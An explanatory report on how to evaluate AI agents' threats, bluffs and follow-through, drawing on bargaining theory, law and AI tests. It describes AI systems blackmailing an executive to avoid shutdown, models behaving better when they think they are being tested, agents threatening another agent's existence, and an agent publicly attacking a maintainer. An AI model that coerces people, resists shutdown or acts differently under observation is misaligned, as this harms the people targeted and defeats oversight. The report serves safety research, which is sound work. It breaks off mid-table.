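# Measuring whether AI agents carry out their threats or bluff

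## What a threat is and what can happen after it

A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm someone unless that person does something, or refrains from doing it. AI systems that bargain, place orders or manage accounts for people can make threats. Some of these threats would lead to real harm if the other side refused, and others are bluffs. Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour therefore have to decide whether to measure the threats themselves, the harm that follows a refusal, or whatever would make a system go through with the harm.

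Suppose a manufacturer buys its valves from a single supplier. One AI agent buys for the manufacturer and another sells for the supplier. The buying agent writes that it will cancel all orders unless the price falls by a tenth. This message is a threat, and sending it counts as *issuance* whatever happens next.

The supplier's agent may cut the price. The orders then continue, and nobody learns whether the buyer's agent would have cancelled them. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the more certain a threatener is to act after a refusal, the less likely it is to need to. The supplier's agent may instead hold its price, which is a *refusal*. The buyer's agent can then *execute* the threat by cancelling its orders, or it can keep ordering. An agent's *follow-through rate* is the share of its refused threats that it executes.

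That rate leaves out two other outcomes. The buyer's agent may cancel even though the supplier lowered the price. This could be bad faith or an accident, as with Schelling's watchdog, which deters trespassers by its readiness to bite but sometimes bites someone who never trespassed. The buyer's agent may also cancel without any earlier demand or warning. This is *unannounced harm*, meaning harm of the kind an agent might threaten, done without a threat.

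Both parties in the example are LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes an LLM agent as a system built on such a model, with added components for planning, memory, tool use and observing results that let it pursue a goal over many steps. The model itself still only generates text, so it acts through *tool calls*. It writes an instruction in a fixed format, such as the name of a cancellation function and an order number, and the software around it runs the function and returns the result. The message to the supplier and the cancellation are separate outputs, so an agent can produce either without the other.

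### Threats, promises and warnings

The philosopher Scott Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, uses "threat" for any communication that the speaker will act to harm the recipient's interests, with or without a condition. This report uses a narrower sense, in which the harm must be conditional on what the target does. "We are cancelling your orders on Friday" is an *unconditional announcement*, since nothing the supplier does will save the orders. "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, is phrased like a threat but can't serve the purpose of one, because the listener has no control over the rain. Unconditional announcements of harm can frighten people, but they gain the speaker little and give the recipient time to prepare.

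A working threat also contains a *promise* to do something the target wants, or to spare it something, if it complies. The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks a robber's demand into two conditionals: if the passer-by keeps her valuables he will harm her, and if she hands them over he will not. Without the second, she has no reason to hand over anything. Schelling made the same point about spies and conspirators, whom a government cannot bring into the open merely by threatening relentless pursuit. It must also promise immunity to those who come forward. If a buyer's agent threatens to cancel unless it gets a discount, it has to carry out the threat only when the seller refuses, so an agent whose threats always work never has to carry one out. It does have to keep its promise each time the seller complies. An agent that takes the discount and cancels anyway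 has broken that promise, and a record of what it does after refusals would not show this.

Threats can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary offers. A new supplier loses nothing it already had if it refuses a buyer who says "we will order only if you charge less", but an existing supplier that refuses the same demand would lose its standing orders. The usual test compares the worse of the proposed outcomes with a baseline, which is the normal course of events without the proposal. But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, though almost nobody would describe it that way. Tests of AI agents have the same problem. If the baseline were only an agent's past conduct,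 threats from an agent that routinely harmed its trading partners would be classified as offers.

A *warning* is about harm that would follow whether or not anyone announced it. In Anderson's example, a bystander learns that one man plans to beat up another and tells the intended victim about a danger the bystander did nothing to create. Schelling extended the word to harm that the speaker would want to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because calling them suits him. If he says that he will shoot, it is a threat. If a rival already sells the same valves for less, a buyer's agent that talks of cancelling is giving a warning, because it would benefit from switching. Its cancellation would then be poor evidence that it would do harm against its own interests.

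American labour law has had to distinguish threats from predictions when employers talk about closing a plant if the workers unionise. In its 1969 *Gissel* decision, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an employer to predict a closure if objective facts support the prediction and the consequences are beyond his control, or to report a decision he has already made. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Lenkurt Electric Company* (1971), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the other half of the test, under which a statement is a threat of retaliation if there is any implication that the employer may act on his own initiative for reasons unrelated to economic necessity and known only to him. To apply this test, a judge has to know the employer's economic position as well as the wording of the statement. Similarly, someone classifying an AI agent's messages has to know what the agent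 stands to gain or lose by acting.

### When a refusal has no consequence

If the supplier refuses and the orders keep arriving, the supplier cannot tell why the buyer's agent did not cancel. The agent may have *bluffed*, meaning that it did not plan to cancel when it issued the threat. It may have *backed down*, meaning that it did plan to cancel but later gave up the plan. Or it may have been unable to act because it had no cancellation tool, the tool returned an error, or a manager stepped in.

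Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that some nations have bluffed, and some have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds "when the chips were down". The two cases differ only in what the threatener planned when making the threat. Anderson adds that a bluffer may have "no specific intention one way or the other" about acting, and a threat made in that state is also a bluff under the definition above. This could well be the usual case for LLM agents, since a model can write a threatening sentence because such sentences are common in hard bargaining, before it has settled what it will do if the other side refuses.

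An agent can therefore carry out a threat that was a bluff when it was made. For example, it might have no plan to cancel when it writes the message, but cancel a day later, after the supplier refuses. So whether an agent carries out a threat doesn't prove whether it planned to when it made the threat.

The reason an agent didn't carry out a threat matters for safety even where the outcome is the same. An agent that failed to cancel only because it lacked the tool will presumably cancel once it has the tool. An agent that backed down might not do so next time if the stakes or instructions change. Inaction is strong evidence about future behavior only if the agent never meant to act and that lack of intent is stable.

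### The two-stage game

A simple example shows why it is puzzling that anyone carries out a threat. Suppose the discount raises the buyer's payoff by 3 and lowers the supplier's by 3. Cancelling lowers the buyer's payoff by 1, because it has to find another source, and the supplier's by 10, because it loses business. If the supplier refuses and the buyer does nothing, both payoffs are 0. The two meet only once, each cares only about its own payoff, and each knows the other's payoffs.

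The supplier moves first, and the buyer decides only if the supplier refuses. *Backward induction* solves this kind of game by starting from the last decision. After a refusal, the buyer can cancel and end at −1, or carry on and end at 0. It won't get the discount either way, so it carries on. The supplier can predict this, so it compares −3 for complying with 0 for refusing, and refuses. The threat gains the buyer nothing, even though cancellation would hurt the supplier ten times as much as the buyer.

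In another pair of plans, the buyer will cancel after any refusal, and the supplier complies. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. But it holds only because the supplier complies, so the buyer never has to decide whether to cancel. Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965 that each plan should also remain the best one at every point where a player might have to decide, including points that play never reaches. Game theorists call a pair that passes this stricter test a subgame perfect equilibrium, and in this game the only such pair is the one where the supplier refuses and the buyer does nothing. Schelling had written that someone who makes a threat has "no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after". The threatener wants the concession rather than a fight, and once the other side has refused, carrying out the threat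 can no longer win that concession.

Making the threat bigger does not help against a supplier that is sure of its reasoning. If the supplier would lose 100 from cancellation instead of 10, the buyer would still face a choice between −1 and 0. Size matters if the supplier has doubts. If it assigns probability *p* to execution, it loses 10*p* on average by refusing and 3 by complying, so it should comply when *p* is above 0.3. With damage of 100, the threshold drops to 0.03. Schelling derived the general rule that the threshold is what the target saves by refusing unpunished, divided by the sum of that saving and the extra loss from being punished rather than complying. With damage of 10, that is 3 divided by 3 + 7.

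The supplier's estimate *p* is the threat's *credibility*, and it may be far from the true probability. American union campaigns of the late 1990s offer some evidence that a threat's effect depends on its credibility. Figures in Multinational Monitor, a magazine about corporate conduct, show that unions won only 28 per cent of manufacturing campaigns in which the employer threatened to close the plant. The rate was much higher in industries that cannot easily move, which the magazine attributes to workers there doubting that the employer could follow through. The comparison fits the arithmetic, but it is suggestive at best because the industries differ in other ways too.

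So a purely self-interested threatener in a single encounter would not carry out its threat, a target that knew this would not believe it, and the threat would be pointless. Yet people do make threats and sometimes carry them out, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in those cases. The parties may expect to meet again, or the threatener may have bound itself to act, value revenge, or hope that the target will misjudge it. An LLM agent also might not be reasoning backwards at all. We cannot tell which explanation holds from a threat in a transcript, and we would expect very different behavior when the supplier refuses, depending on the explanation.

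### Tendencies and abilities

Schelling observed that military planners traditionally look at an enemy's capabilities and set aside his intentions, but deterrence is about intentions. AI testing similarly separates capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something, such as find the right order and cancel it, from *propensity evaluations*, which measure what a model tends to do when it is free to choose. Almost any LLM agent with access to a purchasing system can cancel an order, so whether it carries out a threat to do so depends mainly on its propensity.

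A test needs to be designed carefully to distinguish an agent that can't carry out a threat from one that chooses not to. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents under pressure, gives the model proxy tools that only simulate a dangerous capability. The model can misuse them without having the real skill, so what it does with them reflects its choice. A simulated purchasing system could apply the same approach to threats by giving the agent a working cancellation function. If the agent threatens to cancel an order but never uses the function, inability is ruled out, but the agent may have been bluffing or may have backed down.

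Asking the model whether it would carry out a threat is a weaker method. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, list "what would you do" questions among the weak points of current practice, because the model answers them outside any situation with consequences. The problem is especially serious for threats, because a model that answers "yes, I would cancel" has only made another statement, and we still don't know whether its statements match its actions.

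Their own proposal treats a propensity as a position θ on a scale. More capability never hurts, so in the standard model the chance of success only rises with ability. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, and so the chance of success is high only inside a band between a lower limit *b*<sub>l</sub> and an upper limit *b*<sub>u</sub>. Before some adjustments for narrow bands, the formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

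P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − *b*<sub>l</sub>)) · σ(a(*b*<sub>u</sub> − θ))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *a* sets how steep the edges are, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples is a model that prefers red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100, a slight preference for red is enough to make the model choose wrongly when the blue pot holds $101, but it takes a strong one when the blue pot holds $200. A tester can find out how strong the tendency is by varying the stakes from item to item.

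In their experiments, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But the items were easy multiple-choice questions, and the four tendencies studied (colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and answering beyond one's knowledge) have little to do with threats. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on the same method to support work on other propensities. Still, the pots suggest a way to grade follow-through. The cost of execution in the game above was 1, but a tester can set it at 0, 5 or 50, and an agent that still cancels at 50 has a much stronger tendency to carry out its threats than one that cancels only at 0.

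## The case for measuring the threats an agent issues

A threat that works does its damage without anyone carrying it out. If the supplier in the valve example gives in, it loses 3 whether or not the buyer's agent was bluffing. Suppose an agent makes 100 such threats, 95 suppliers give in, and the agent does nothing to the five that refuse. Its follow-through rate is zero, but the suppliers have lost 285 in total. A tester who looked only at what happened after refusals would conclude that this agent was harmless. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at frightening its targets, because fewer of them refuse.

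Counting threats is also practical. A threat is text, so testers can look for it in any transcript, including records of real use, where nobody has arranged for the other side to refuse. They don't need to build a simulated company where the agent can stop orders or leak secrets. Threats can also appear before an agent is able to carry them out. An agent that can only send emails may still threaten to stop a company's orders, which gives its operator a reason to hesitate before connecting it to the purchasing system.

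### Blackmail in English law

Criminal law offers a precedent for treating the threat itself as the wrong. Under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*, which applies in England and Wales, a person commits blackmail by making an "unwarranted demand with menaces" in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. It is still blackmail if the victim never pays and the threat is never carried out. The Court of Appeal, in *R v Pogmore* (2017), called blackmail a "conduct" offence and not a "result offence". It discussed *Treacy*, an earlier case in which a man posted a letter on the Isle of Wight demanding £175 from someone in West Germany. Three of the five judges in the House of Lords held that he had made his demand when he posted the letter, so the prosecution did not need to prove that anyone had received it.

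A bluff can be blackmail under English law. In 2008 Lewis Lambert telephoned a woman, pretended to be her grandson, and said that people had tied him up and wanted £5,000. She didn't pay. His lawyer argued that a blackmailer must either propose to carry out the menace or be able to. The Court of Appeal, in *R v Lambert* (2009), disagreed and endorsed the trial judge's view that "it is how the demand and menace affects the victim that matters". According to the Judicial Commission of NSW, the blackmail offence in New South Wales, Australia, derives from the English one.

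The analogy is limited because a court deals with a threat already made, whereas a safety tester also wants to know what an agent will do next. Section 21 also exempts a person who believes that the demand has reasonable grounds and that the menaces are a proper way to back it up. A buyer who threatens to stop ordering unless the price falls will usually believe both. A tester who counts threats needs a similar exemption, or ordinary hard bargaining will score the same as extortion.

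### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

The best-known count of AI threats comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 it tested 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. The model learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down that day and replace it, and that he was having an affair, but nobody told it to blackmail him. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a global outlook that the replacement model shared.

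Claude Opus 4 wrote to Kyle that his wife and the board would receive documentation of the affair if he went ahead. It added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." This is a complete threat in the sense defined earlier, because it threatens harm if Kyle refuses and promises silence if he complies. Other messages were less direct. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle only that he had personal considerations deserving careful thought, and in its written reasoning it described the message as hinting at consequences without explicit threats. So although threats are visible in transcripts, someone still has to interpret them. Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, do most of this by classifying the transcripts.

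Anthropic ran each model 100 times in each version. In the version without a goal conflict, Alex had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities, so the only pressure on Alex came from being replaced.

| Model | Blackmail rate with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail rate with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
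| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 |

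When Anthropic removed both the replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. The high rates therefore come from models under pressure, which Anthropic had deliberately left with few other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board could not be reached, and that any successor would share his views. Anthropic also acknowledged that presenting the affair and the shutdown together may have prompted the models to connect them.

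The table is a poor ranking of developers because Anthropic adjusted the prompts to raise the rates of two of its own models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4. The threat rates also depend on the prompt. Removing the goal conflict cut GPT-4.1's rate from 80 per cent to about zero, but Claude Opus 3's only fell from 51 to 38 per cent. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from zero to 12 per cent. Three safety rules, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, cut Opus 4's rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

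Anthropic then asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs of the replacement scenario, the model stated that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent, stated that it was a test in 64.8 per cent, and took no position in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real (about 59 of 107) and 6.5 per cent of those it called a test (about 21 of 324).

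The gap suggests that tests may understate how often a model would threaten people in real use. But Anthropic did not assign the belief at random. The model decided for itself in each run, and whatever led it to call a scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely. As Anthropic noted, the model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice. The 55 per cent rate is also well below the 86 per cent or more that Opus 4 reached when nobody asked whether the scenario was real, so asking may itself have had some effect.

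None of these runs shows what a model would do if Kyle refused. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a public adaptation of Anthropic's code in an open library of AI tests, gives the model one system message and one user message containing the emails. A second model then grades the response. Kyle never answers, so he cannot refuse, and the model has no later turn in which to expose him. The original text-based runs presumably ended at the same point. In the repeat results listed in the documentation, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 90 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 60 per cent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 30 per cent and GPT-4o in none. These rates are all lower than Anthropic's, but each is based on ten runs.

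Even with more turns, the threat would be awkward to carry out, because Alex couldn't send the documents after Kyle had wiped it. Alex would have to send them before five o'clock or schedule a message to go out later.

The models could expose Kyle straight away, and in at least two runs they did so without threatening him first. Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed his wife, posing as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash told all the company's employees. Both are cases of unannounced harm, which a count of threats leaves out.

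### Lower rates in later models

Anthropic's newer models rarely make this kind of threat in tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (Anthropic, 2025), the safety report for that model, describes large improvements and very few harmful actions of this kind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original study, notes that later system cards also report substantial progress on the blackmail tests. *From 8B to Frontier*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, found blackmail rates of at most 1 per cent in every condition for three recent Claude models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V3.2, however, still blackmailed in 94 per cent of runs.

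Part of the improvement came from training on very similar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios that resembled the test, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In the paper's experiments, this kind of training lowered scores on the blackmail test and related tests but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Training a model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas worked better, although this material looked much less like the test.

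A low threat count can be falsely reassuring. A developer can train a model to stop writing blackmail emails in a familiar scenario without changing the tendencies that made the emails worrying. The risk is smaller if testers keep changing the scenarios, but the count has to stay low in situations that the developer did not train on.

Models may also behave well because they recognise the test. Anthropic included the blackmail suite in its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) but withheld the full results. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that the model, like Sonnet 4.5, had often said it was being tested, and that the company did not trust the suite to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. A rate of zero could therefore mean a model no longer resorts to blackmail or has learned to recognise this scenario.

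Modest evidence supports the idea that such tests can give early warning. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case of agentic misalignment in real use. A year later Lynch and colleagues described one outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The earlier tests had shown that models might resort to coercion when someone obstructed them. But Lynch and colleagues mention no threat before the attack, so a monitor searching the agent's messages for threats might have found nothing beforehand.

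### Threats against an AI subordinate

Unlike Kyle, the target in Manager Coercion Bench refuses. Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) at the research group Compassion in Machine Learning built this test, described in *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, to see how one AI agent treats another that won't do what it asks. The model under test works at a fictional analytics company and needs a small piece of work, such as a summary or a tidied data file, from an agent called Atlas. Atlas, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, politely declines every time. The tested model can message Atlas again, report the task as complete, or report that it failed.

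Each message is scored on a nine-step scale of pressure. The first step is a plain request, and the top two are threats to Atlas's standing and to its existence. A conversation's score is the highest step the model reaches in up to 12 turns. In the default version, the model labels its own messages. In another version, a separate model does the scoring, and the model being tested cannot see the scale. Every model attempted ten tasks three times in each version. No model was instructed to apply pressure.

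The results differed sharply by developer. In the default version, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had average top scores of seven or more. Together they threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 generally went no further than describing the task differently, and made one such threat in 60 conversations during a later repeat. Brazilek and colleagues have since added four newer models, Fable 5, Opus 5, Sol and Terra, to a public leaderboard.

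Giving the tested model authority over Atlas made the threats more common. By default, the model is a colleague who coordinates the work. When Brazilek and colleagues made it Atlas's manager and hid the scale, the four non-Anthropic models threatened Atlas's existence in 166 of 240 conversations, up from 109 of 240 for a coordinator. Gemini's threats did not increase, since it already made them in most conversations. When Atlas refused because of a genuine scheduling conflict, Grok and GPT-5.2 seemed to moderate their pressure, but Gemini and DeepSeek still escalated to threats against its existence.

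When Brazilek and colleagues added an instruction not to coerce, these threats disappeared in every model. This suggests that the threats are a default behavior that operators can turn off, at least in this setting. A threat count therefore depends heavily on the operator's instructions, much as Anthropic's rates did.

The tested model had no way to shut Atlas down, remove it from the project or lower its rating, so it could not carry out a threat. Brazilek and colleagues list the absence of enacted harm among the study's limitations. DeepSeek threatened Atlas with shutdown in nearly every conversation, but in longer ones it later went back to asking politely. A model would do this after a failed threat if it had been bluffing, or if it had been sincere but unable to shut Atlas down, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

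Some of the threats may also have been closer to warnings. In the scenario, Atlas faces decommissioning if it does not deliver the work, whatever the other agent writes to it, so a message saying that it will be shut down if it keeps refusing may simply be true. The message becomes a threat when the sender says that it will cause the shutdown, for instance by recommending it. The failure report is the closest thing in this design to carrying out a threat, because the company would learn from it that Atlas had not done its job. But an honest agent would file the same report without having threatened anyone, so the report is not evidence that an agent followed through on a threat.

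### Large threats and high-stakes conflict

Some researchers want to track threats because of what far more powerful systems might do with them. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, especially suffering that advanced AI systems might inflict deliberately during conflicts with one another. *Measurement Research Agenda*, which Taylor wrote for the centre, lists properties that would make an AI system more likely to start or escalate such a conflict. One is a tendency to make large threats in conflicts with other agents. The size of a threat matters because a large enough one can work even on a target that thinks it is probably a bluff, as in the valve example.

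Taylor's list has a separate entry for a tendency to enact or recommend large punishments against wrongdoers. It also includes spite, which she defines as a preference for frustrating what other agents want. An agent could make enormous threats and never punish anyone, or punish harshly without warning. Her agenda therefore supports measuring threats alongside these other properties, not in place of them.

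She is also cautious about what any such measurement can predict. Researchers care most about conflicts between powerful systems in real use, but they cannot simulate these well enough to check their predictions directly, and may never be able to. She instead proposes looking for measurements that predict behaviour across the situations researchers can check. She suggests comparing different measures of the same property, seeing which better predicts behaviour in new contexts when they disagree, and testing whether small changes in wording alter the result.

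The blackmail results give reason to doubt that last check, because a small addition to the prompt changed Llama 4 Maverick's rate and the goal conflict changed GPT-4.1's almost completely. A low score in one scenario also doesn't guarantee a low score in another. In *From 8B to Frontier*, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49 per cent of runs.

### Bluffers get the same score

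The main objection to counting threats is that the count doesn't distinguish a bluffer from an agent that would carry out its threat. Suppose two models each blackmail Kyle in 80 of 100 runs. If Kyle refuses, one would always expose the affair and the other never would. Their scores are identical, but Kyle has much more to lose by refusing the first. An operator would also want to treat them differently, perhaps by blocking the first model's outgoing email as soon as it made a threat.

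Defenders of the count can reply that Kyle doesn't know which model he is dealing with. He has to decide before five o'clock with little more than the message to go on. If he cancels the shutdown to protect his marriage, the bluffing model has coerced him as effectively as the other model would have, overriding a decision that was his to make. This doesn't settle how much each outcome should weigh against the damage from executed threats.

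Neither experiment measured how often that happens, though. Both counted threats, but Kyle never replies and Atlas never gives in. Measuring the harm done by successful threats would also require recording how targets respond. The argument for counting threats is strongest when the target is meeting an agent for the first time. A supplier that has dealt with many copies of the same model, and has seen that nothing follows a refusal, will stop giving in, and a count of that model's threats will then overstate the harm they do.

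## The case for measuring threats carried out after refusal

In the valve example, a supplier that gives in loses exactly what the buyer gains. If it refuses and the buyer cancels, both are worse off, by 11 in total. Some researchers think evaluations should concentrate on the second outcome, because they see a coerced payment as mostly moving resources from one party to another and carrying out a threat as destroying them. A tester who agrees would refuse an agent's demands and record whether it carries out its threat and how much damage it does.

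Bluffing is still a problem, but it may deserve lower priority, because an agent that bluffs constantly could do less damage overall than one that rarely makes threats but usually carries them out.

### Execution as the main cost of conflict

Much of this argument comes from people who study conflict between advanced AI systems. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes carrying out threats as inefficient, much like going to war. The threatener loses something directly by doing harm and may also face retaliation or legal action. In Clifton's model of a threat, if the target gives in, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener acts, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The combined loss is zero in the first case and 12 in the second.

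Clifton also uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries want a territory they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 3 by fighting. Each can then expect to gain 2 from a war. If they let a simulator they both trust pick the winner, one country still ends up with nothing, but each can expect to gain 5 because they avoid the losses from fighting.

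Clifton gives several reasons why a threatener could carry out a threat after a refusal, even though backward induction suggests that a self-interested one never would. In his model, by making a threat, the threatener commits to carrying it out if the target refuses. There are two stable outcomes: either the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in, or the target is set on refusing and the threatener makes no threat. If each side acts as though its own preferred outcome will prevail, the threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both lose.

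AI systems might also acquire the human tendency to carry out threats at a loss. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits even though it costs them money. Clifton treats such a rejection as equivalent to carrying out a threat, and suggests that systems trained alongside other agents might develop similar tendencies.

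The losses from failed bargaining will probably grow, perhaps massively, as the parties become more capable. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) starts with the most extreme case, in which an AI system controls valuable resources and has learned what humans care about. Another system could extort it by threatening whatever would violate human preferences most, such as killing people. If the first system hands over the resources, its owners suffer a serious loss, but the people survive. The catastrophe would come from carrying out the threat, and Baumann's stated aim is to avoid the worst outcomes of threats being carried out, even if the extortion continues.

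### A formula for the harm

A simple formula shows where this view differs from the one that counts threats:

harm = n[(1 − r)C + rfD] + U

Here *n* is the number of threats an agent issues and *r* is the share that targets refuse. *C* is what a target loses by complying, and *f* is the follow-through rate. *D* is the damage when the agent carries out a threat, and *U* is unannounced harm. The first term inside the brackets covers threats that succeed, and the second covers threats the agent carries out after a refusal.

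In a hypothetical example, agent A makes many threats but rarely carries them out, while agent B makes fewer but usually carries them out. Targets refuse 70 per cent of each agent's threats. Each threat carried out does 10 units of damage, and neither agent does any harm it hasn't threatened.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats issued | 240 | 40 |
| Follow-through rate | 5% | 80% |
| Threats that succeed | 72 | 12 |
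| Threats refused | 168 | 28 |
| Threats executed, on average | 8.4 | 22.4 |
| Total harm | 72C + 84 | 12C + 224 |

A tester who counts threats will rate A six times as bad as B, but one who counts threats carried out will rate B almost three times as bad as A. Total harm depends on *C*, the harm a target suffers by complying. If *C* is 1, A does harm of 156 and B does 236. If *C* is 3, A does 300 and B does 260. The totals are equal when *C* is about 2.33.

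Two testers can therefore agree on every fact about these agents and still rank them differently if they disagree about how bad compliance is compared with execution. If *D* were 100, B would do more harm unless the harm from compliance, *C*, were above about 23. This is why people who worry about enormous threats tend to care most about execution. But an agent that can make a bigger threat can also demand more, so *C* may rise with *D*.

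The refusal rate also depends on what targets believe. If complying does a target 3 units of harm, A's follow-through rate of 5 per cent is far below the 30 per cent threshold from the valve game, so the 72 targets that give in to A are making a mistake. If all 240 knew the true rate, they would refuse. A would then carry out 12 threats on average, and the harm it does would fall from 300 to 120. Well-informed targets of B would give in because its threats are very credible, so B would carry out none, even though B itself had not changed. A record of B's past dealings may therefore contain no refusals, so a tester who wants to know how B responds to refusal has to refuse it.

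The damage figure should be the average for the threats an agent carries out, which may differ from the average for the threats it issues. Suppose half of A's threats are to do damage of 1 and half are to do damage of 19, so the average is still 10. If A carries out only the small ones, its 8.4 executions do total damage of 8.4, not the 84 we would get by using the average of 10.

A test that measures only what happens after refusals also leaves out *U*. If A harmed 14 targets without warning, at 10 each, its total would rise by 140, making it exactly as harmful as B even if complying did no harm. The Anthropic runs in which models exposed Kyle's affair without first threatening him count toward *U*.

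### How much of a concession is really lost

*C* is the target's loss, and some or all of it may be the threatener's gain. Subtracting that gain can change the ranking. In the valve game *C* is 3, so A does more harm than B if only the suppliers' losses count. If the buyers' gains and losses count as well, a successful threat causes no net loss and an execution causes a net loss of 11. A's total is then about 92 and B's is about 246. A would again be the worse agent only if each successful threat wasted about 2.6 on top of the price cut of 3.

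Coercion can waste that much or more. *The welfare cost of lawlessness*, a study of Somali piracy, used shipping contracts to estimate that the rise in attacks in 2008 increased shipping costs by around 8 to 12 per cent on routes exposed to the pirates. It estimates that the pirates took in about $120 million and caused a welfare loss of more than $630 million, over five times their revenue.

This doesn't separate the cost of paying pirates from the cost of the attacks themselves, so it isn't an estimate of *C*. But it suggests that coercion can be costly for people who are never threatened, since higher shipping prices affect everyone who uses the route. The formula leaves out these costs. If buying agents often made threats, suppliers might keep larger cash reserves or refuse to deal with automated buyers. The cost of those precautions would probably depend on how often agents make threats,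 even if most were bluffs.

Complying with a threat isn't always just a transfer of money. In Anthropic's scenario, Kyle complies by cancelling the shutdown. His company then keeps running a system that has just blackmailed one of its executives, and the loss of control could matter far more than exposure of the affair. Even a payment can have lasting effects because, as Baumann acknowledges, a malicious agent may become more powerful with the resources it extorts.

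Gains to others can also offset some of the damage from carrying out a threat. If the buyer cancels its valve orders and buys elsewhere, a competing supplier gains some of the business the first one lost. The argument for concentrating on execution is stronger when the threatened act, such as destroying data or hurting people, benefits nobody.

Some threats may be justified even when they are carried out. A buyer's agent might threaten to cancel an order unless the supplier replaces a batch of cracked valves, then cancel it when the supplier refuses. Taylor warns against confusing punitiveness, the tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately, with desirable behaviour such as enforcing norms or deterring misconduct. A tester who counts the threats an agent carries out therefore has to judge whether the demand was reasonable and the harm proportionate.

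### Surrogate goals

One proposed safeguard aims to make executed threats harmless without reducing the number of threats. The idea is to give an agent an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, in the hope that threateners will target that goal instead of something the owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" a year later.

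Baumann's example is a woman called Alice who fears death threats. She makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere, and Alice may still pay because she wants to prevent it. But if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, a sphere gets made and Alice stays alive. People can't easily change what they want like this, so Baumann thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems.

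Clifton gives a numerical example in which an AI representative bargains for the target. The representative treats a threat to the surrogate goal as seriously as a threat to the target's real interests.

| Outcome | Target's real payoff | Payoff as the representative sees it | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative gives in | −5 | −5 | 5 |
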